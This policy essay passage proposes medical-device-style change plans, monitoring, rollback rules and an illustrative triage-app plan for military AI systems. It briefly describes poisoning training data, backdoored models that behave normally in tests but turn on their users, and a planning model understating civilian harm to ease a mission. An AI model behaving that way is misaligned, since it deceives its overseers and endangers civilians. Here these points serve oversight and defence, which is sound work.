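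The developers then tested the app on 5,895 patients. It rated 261 of the 543 with haemorrhage (48 per cent) as high risk, compared with 374 of the 5,352 without it (7 per cent). It wrongly rated 25 of the patients with haemorrhage as low risk. Results were consistent across groups, except for weaker evidence that a high rating indicates haemorrhage in patients with penetrating injuries, mainly because there were few such patients. Army medics may need that evidence most, because bullets and shrapnel cause penetrating injuries.

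Target recognition has a narrower purpose than most software, but the conditions it operates in change faster. ARI, a US advocacy group, reports that the computer vision in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting project, was trained mainly on data from the war in Afghanistan. It was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and had to be retrained on new satellite images. This was ordinary drift, and nobody was trying to fool the software. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes deception in Chinese exercises, where decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons and the side that was fooled lost about half its forces.

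A planning adviser meets the fewest conditions. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) considers AI that advises leaders on whether to start a war, and argues that nobody can prove such advice wrong because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. There are also few past decisions to learn from, and each usually involves a new enemy. Planning within a war is somewhat easier to check because commanders make many more decisions, but a good plan can still fail because of bad luck.

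The military cases also differ in who can refuse an update, because the Pentagon reviews its own weapons. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. An update rule that existed only as Pentagon policy would be easy to set aside, so Congress would probably have to write the power to refuse updates into law.

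### Change plans

A change plan for a triage aid could work much as it does for a hospital device. The Army could list changes such as retraining on data from new casualties or supporting a second vital-signs monitor, and set a test for each change. The Army's triage app, APPRAISE-HRI, supported only one model of monitor when FDA cleared it, and it has no authorised change plan according to the 510(k) Database.

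The main change should be to the test data. HJF, a foundation that helped develop the app, says that the training data came from civilian trauma patients. Lagasse reports that the team collected data on 2,688 patients, excluded 1,029 of them, and filtered out readings distorted by air-ambulance transport. This is sensible when training a model, but a medic in a moving vehicle will get distorted readings too. A battlefield test should therefore include poor data and count how often the app gives a wrong answer or none.

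Simulation can help where real casualties are scarce. *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties* (Jin, Frock and colleagues, 2024) used a computer model of the heart and lungs to generate synthetic casualties. Its AI model took ten minutes of a casualty's vital signs and predicted how the casualty would respond over the next hour to different fluid allocations. Synthetic casualties are useful for building an update, but testing on them cannot reveal a mistake in the computer model that generated them. The final test should therefore use real patients, even if most are civilians.

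For target recognition, a plan could permit retraining on listed types of vehicle in named regions, with a separate test for each. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that repeated tuning for one setting can make a system worse in places where nobody has tested it. A new region or class of target should therefore need a new approval.

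Retraining on data from the field is the most routine change to medical AI devices, but in war it is also a security risk. An enemy who knows that a force retrains on recent drone video can stage scenes for the drones to film. ARI warns that such "poisoned" data could train a model to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. The plan would need rules on where training images come from, and an office outside the development team should keep a secret test set that includes decoys.

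Listing changes in advance fails when the next change depends on the enemy's next tactic. A regulator could instead approve an emergency procedure with a short, fixed test. An update that passed this test would expire after 30 days unless it also passed the full test. This goes beyond what the FDA allows, and it would be safest for updates that make the software more cautious, such as one that stops it marking a type of vehicle the enemy has begun to imitate.

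A change plan for a general planning adviser mostly fails because the adviser has no stable purpose, and permission for "any lawful use" does not give it one. A plan could still cover narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as calculating a convoy's fuel or finding the report that supports a claim. It could not cover advice on whether to attack a bridge, because there is no agreed test for such advice. Even a good test result would be weaker evidence than in medicine. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its users when a particular condition arises.

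### Monitoring

Military developers already accept that they should monitor medical AI after release. MRDC, the Army's medical research command, quotes one of its regulatory scientists recommending regular checks on the data throughout a model's life. Finding out what happened to the casualties is harder. According to HJF, most deaths in combat occur before the casualty reaches a treatment facility. Hospital records alone would therefore omit many of the people for whom a wrong rating mattered most, so the Army would also have to link the aid's records to post-mortem findings.

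The small number of cases is a further obstacle. Suppose a force treats 40 soldiers with serious bleeding in a year and the aid rates 19 of them as high risk. That is 48 per cent, the same as in APPRAISE-HRI's validation, but the true rate could plausibly be from 33 to 63 per cent. Allied forces could pool their records, although they would first have to agree on what counts as serious bleeding.

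When a target recognition system makes an error, the people who know most about it may be unable to report it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 attack in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said the three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

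A patient can complain to a hospital, a manufacturer or FDA, whereas Barakat had to persuade the organisation that had carried out the attack. A military version of adverse event reporting would need to accept claims from survivors, journalists and aid groups, and someone outside the chain of command would need to investigate them. Investigators would also need a log of each strike that records which version of the software marked the target and what the officers saw.

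Secrecy makes this work difficult for outsiders. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the US military introduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed. If civilian deaths rose from 10 to 20 while strikes rose from 100 to 400, for example, deaths per strike would have halved. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate for strikes that Maven aided, because the number of those strikes is classified. The military could publish totals after a delay without revealing how the software works.

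An enemy can also make monitoring misleading by saving a good decoy for a major battle, whereas a hospital scanner's faults are not timed to do harm. Months of accurate results would then be a poor guide to how the system would perform in that battle. The best substitute is a team that regularly tries to deceive the system. Talbert took part in an exercise in which a man slipped past an AI system watching hotel cameras by lowering his head and wearing a simple disguise. The software had given that camera a low priority, and an analyst found the man only by rewinding the video. An ordinary check for technical faults would have missed the problem because nothing had malfunctioned.

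This is also an example of what Talbert calls the "triage trap", in which software determines which options reach a commander. An officer who sees three possible targets can reject a bad one, but cannot choose a fourth that the software left out. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval is an even weaker safeguard if the officer sees only one option.

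Talbert proposes that military doctrine should make software show competing explanations and alternative targets where the stakes are high. Analysts would record their own judgement before seeing the software's confidence score, and whoever authorised a strike would explain it in one sentence. These measures would require more time and staff, and Talbert accepts that they may be impractical when a unit has only seconds to defend itself.

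Monitoring could extend this idea to the options the software discards. Suppose it reviews 1,000 objects and shows officers 20, but 10 of the other 980 also deserved their attention. Checking a random 98 of those 980 would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. For a planning adviser, a separate team could draft its own options for a sample of operations before seeing the model's. If the team kept finding good options the model had missed, the model's users would know they had a problem, even if nobody could prove which plan was best.

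Counting how often planners use the model would be a poor alternative, although the Pentagon's strategy makes future funding for AI tools depend mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". Planners may use a model often because its output matches their own views. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model might understate expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. There may also be too few users for a controlled comparison. Müller and colleagues note that A/B testing may be largely ineffective with only a handful of senior users, who change with each government.

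### Recall and rollback

A triage aid is the easiest of the three to withdraw, because a medic can go back to assessing casualties by hand. The medic needs regular practice at this. The medic must also be able to switch versions offline, because a phone at the front may not receive a recall notice for days.

If an enemy is jamming communications, headquarters cannot patch target-recognition software or order it to switch off. Engineers could make each version stop selecting targets after a fixed period unless someone renews it. That would limit the damage from a faulty attack drone, but it could leave a ship defenceless if its missile-defence software expired during an attack. It would be safer for defensive systems to revert to an older version with simpler rules when the period ends.

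Rolling back to an older version is riskier when the enemy has studied it. If the force updated its software because the enemy had learned to fool version 3, returning to version 3 would bring the weakness back. The force should therefore test old versions against current enemy tactics as well as on old images.

Corrective measures can also cause new accidents. ARI gives an example from 2003, when a US Patriot missile battery shot down an allied Tornado aircraft. The Army then told crews to keep launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. An officer later ordered launchers to the ready setting as a precaution, which triggered an automatic attack on a second friendly aircraft. The case suggests that a military change plan should require tests of the procedures for stopping and restarting a weapon, as well as of new versions.

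ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven. Some of this evidence comes from research on drivers of automated cars, and deciding whether a blurred shape is a bus or a missile launcher may take longer. ARI also notes that the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, which it argues is too little time to properly assess and override a recommendation. A five-second minimum may be better than none, but it would not give operators enough time to check a recommendation properly.

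Switching off a planning adviser is technically simple, but finding everything the faulty version influenced is harder, because its suggestions may already be part of several plans. Each plan would need a record of the model version and the advice used. Müller and colleagues recommend preparing shutdown strategies in advance, since the software may be connected to many other processes. Staff would also need to practise planning without the adviser.

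### An illustrative change plan for a triage aid

The following plan is an illustration, and neither FDA nor the Army has proposed it. It is for an imaginary phone app that goes further than APPRAISE-HRI by ranking casualties for evacuation. A medic sees every casualty on the list and can overrule the ranking.

The app makes two estimates for each casualty: the chance of dying without evacuation, *u*, and the chance of surviving with it, *s*. It then calculates a score:

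score = *w* × *u* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

The weight *w*, set at 0.8, determines how much urgency counts compared with the chance of survival. The app also flags a casualty as urgent if *u* is above a fixed threshold. In the original tests, it flagged 90 per cent of the patients who turned out to need surgery or a transfusion within two hours ("urgent cases" in the plan).

| Part of the plan | Contents |
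|---|---|
| Permitted technical updates | Retraining on new patients, support for another sensor that measures the same vital signs, and security patches |
| Value changes | The weight *w* and the threshold for urgency. Only the Pentagon's most senior health official may change them, in writing, with reasons and after legal advice |
| Prohibited changes | Ranking by nationality, side, unit or military rank; learning in the field; hiding casualties from the medic; using the software to choose targets |
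| Acceptance criteria | A test on at least 1,000 urgent cases and 1,000 other patients, all new to the developers. The plausible range must rule out a loss of more than 3 points of sensitivity, or a rise of more than 5 points in false alarms, against both the original and the latest version. Measured sensitivity must be at least 85 per cent for blunt and for penetrating injuries |
| Monitoring triggers | A review within 72 hours if medics overrule more than 20 per cent of rankings in a month, if more than 5 per cent of casualties give no usable reading, or if a casualty dies whom the app failed to flag |
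| Rollback rules | A return to the previous version if the app misses 10 or more in a block of 50 confirmed urgent cases. Each phone stores that version, and medics carry a paper procedure in case neither version works |

If sensitivity were still 90 per cent, the app would miss 10 or more of 50 urgent cases in only about one block in 40. If sensitivity had fallen to 80 per cent, it would miss that many in more than half of the blocks.

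#### A new sensor

The developers want to replace the monitor's inflatable cuff with an adhesive patch. The patch measures the same vital signs, so the change is on the permitted list. They test it in civilian hospitals on patients who wear both sensors, and false alarms do not change. The results for urgent cases are:

| Type of injury | Urgent cases | Flagged with the cuff | Flagged with the patch |
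|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 800 | 720 (90%) | 726 (91%) |
| Penetrating | 200 | 180 (90%) | 164 (82%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 890 (89%) |

The two sensors produce different results in 70 of the 1,000 cases. The true change in overall sensitivity could therefore plausibly range from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6, which is within the 3-point margin. But the update fails because the app flags only 82 per cent of urgent cases with penetrating injuries. Medics keep using the cuff while the developers look for the cause. The developers need new patients for the next test. They could instead ask FDA to authorise the patch for blunt injuries only, but a medic might then have to carry both sensors.

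The test requires many urgent cases. With 500 urgent cases and the same proportions, the plausible range would have extended to a loss of 3.3 points, so the patch would have failed on overall sensitivity too. APPRAISE-HRI's validation had only 543 patients with haemorrhage. Civilian hospitals also see few blast injuries, so the plan sets no criterion for them, and the app's instructions should tell medics about this gap.

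#### A new priority

The Army then proposes lowering *w* from 0.8 to 0.5. Suppose one helicopter place is left for two casualties:

| Casualty | Chance of dying without evacuation | Chance of surviving with it | Score at *w* = 0.8 | Score at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B | 60% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.70 |

With the old weight, the app sends A for evacuation, and with the new weight of 0.5 it sends B. At 0.5, the app always favours the casualty whose chance of survival would rise most with evacuation. A's chance would rise from 10 to 30 per cent, and B's from 40 to 80. The Army's proposed change is therefore meant to save more lives in total, but it would leave behind more of the people in greatest danger.

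The app's estimates have not changed, so the update would pass every acceptance criterion in the plan. The plan still requires the health official to decide whether to approve it. Before deciding, the official asks the developers to run the app with the old and new weights on records of 1,000 past casualties, who had 400 evacuation places between them. With the new weight, 60 of the places go to different people. About 12 more casualties would be expected to survive, but the number of the most urgent casualties left behind would rise from 30 to 75.

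No test can show whether that exchange is right, so the official has to decide and sign the reasons. Lawyers have to confirm that the new ranking still rests on urgent medical reasons, as the First Geneva Convention requires. If the official approves the change, testers check that the app ranks every recorded casualty as the new formula requires. They can insist on a perfect match because the ranking is simple arithmetic. The change should reach every unit on the same date, after medics have learned about it, so that a soldier's place in the queue does not depend on which version a medic's phone is running.

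If *w* were just one of the model's many settings, a developer could make the same change in a routine update. The plan prevents this by keeping the ranking rule separate from the estimates. This separation would be much harder for developers of a language model.

### Objections to borrowing medical rules

Military leaders may object that review is too slow for war. The Pentagon's strategy calls for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. The objection has some merit, because a force that waits six months to correct a known weakness may lose people every day.

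But review is often a small part of the delay. The head of the APPRAISE-HRI team became interested in the idea in 2001, and FDA's review took 190 days of the more than 20 years that followed. A change plan would remove even that delay for the updates it lists. The strongest case for skipping tests is an emergency in which the current version is already failing, and even then it may be safer to switch off the faulty function than to install an untested replacement. Talbert distinguishes missile defence, where a delay of seconds can be fatal, from deliberate strikes, where there is usually time to think. The same distinction could determine which updates get an emergency route.

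Secrecy is a harder problem. If the plan is classified, the public cannot tell whether the criteria are strict or whether anyone enforces them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that a voluntary group of countries develop shared standards for testing AI weapons. They argue that countries can do this without disclosing sensitive details, because each government would test its own systems. This would help governments agree on what a good test looks like, but it would not provide an independent check on the results.

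Inspectors with security clearance could do part of what FDA does, if they reported to the legislature and could block an update. Parts of the plan could also be public. The weight in the triage example would be of little use to an enemy, and soldiers have a strong claim to know how the Army would rank them if they were wounded. The range at which a drone recognises a camouflaged tank should stay secret. Its error rate for ambulances is a harder case, because civilians have an interest in knowing it and an enemy might exploit it. Delayed publication may be the best compromise, although it comes too late for people the weapon has already harmed.

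The most fundamental objection is that medical rules could make an unacceptable use look acceptable. The FDA authorises devices meant to help the patients they are used on, whereas a targeting system is meant to help its owner harm someone else. A certificate showing that an update stayed within a 3-point margin might reassure people about a weapon that nobody should have built. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to prohibit AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers, however well the systems perform.

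A government could reply that it would decide whether to allow a use before considering any change plan, as FDA considers a device's purpose before its updates. ARI's proposed certification would also require each system's documents to list the uses for which the system is unsuitable. These safeguards work only if someone has the authority to prohibit a use and is willing to do so. An office that only reviewed updates could approve many updates to a weapon without having to consider whether the weapon should exist.
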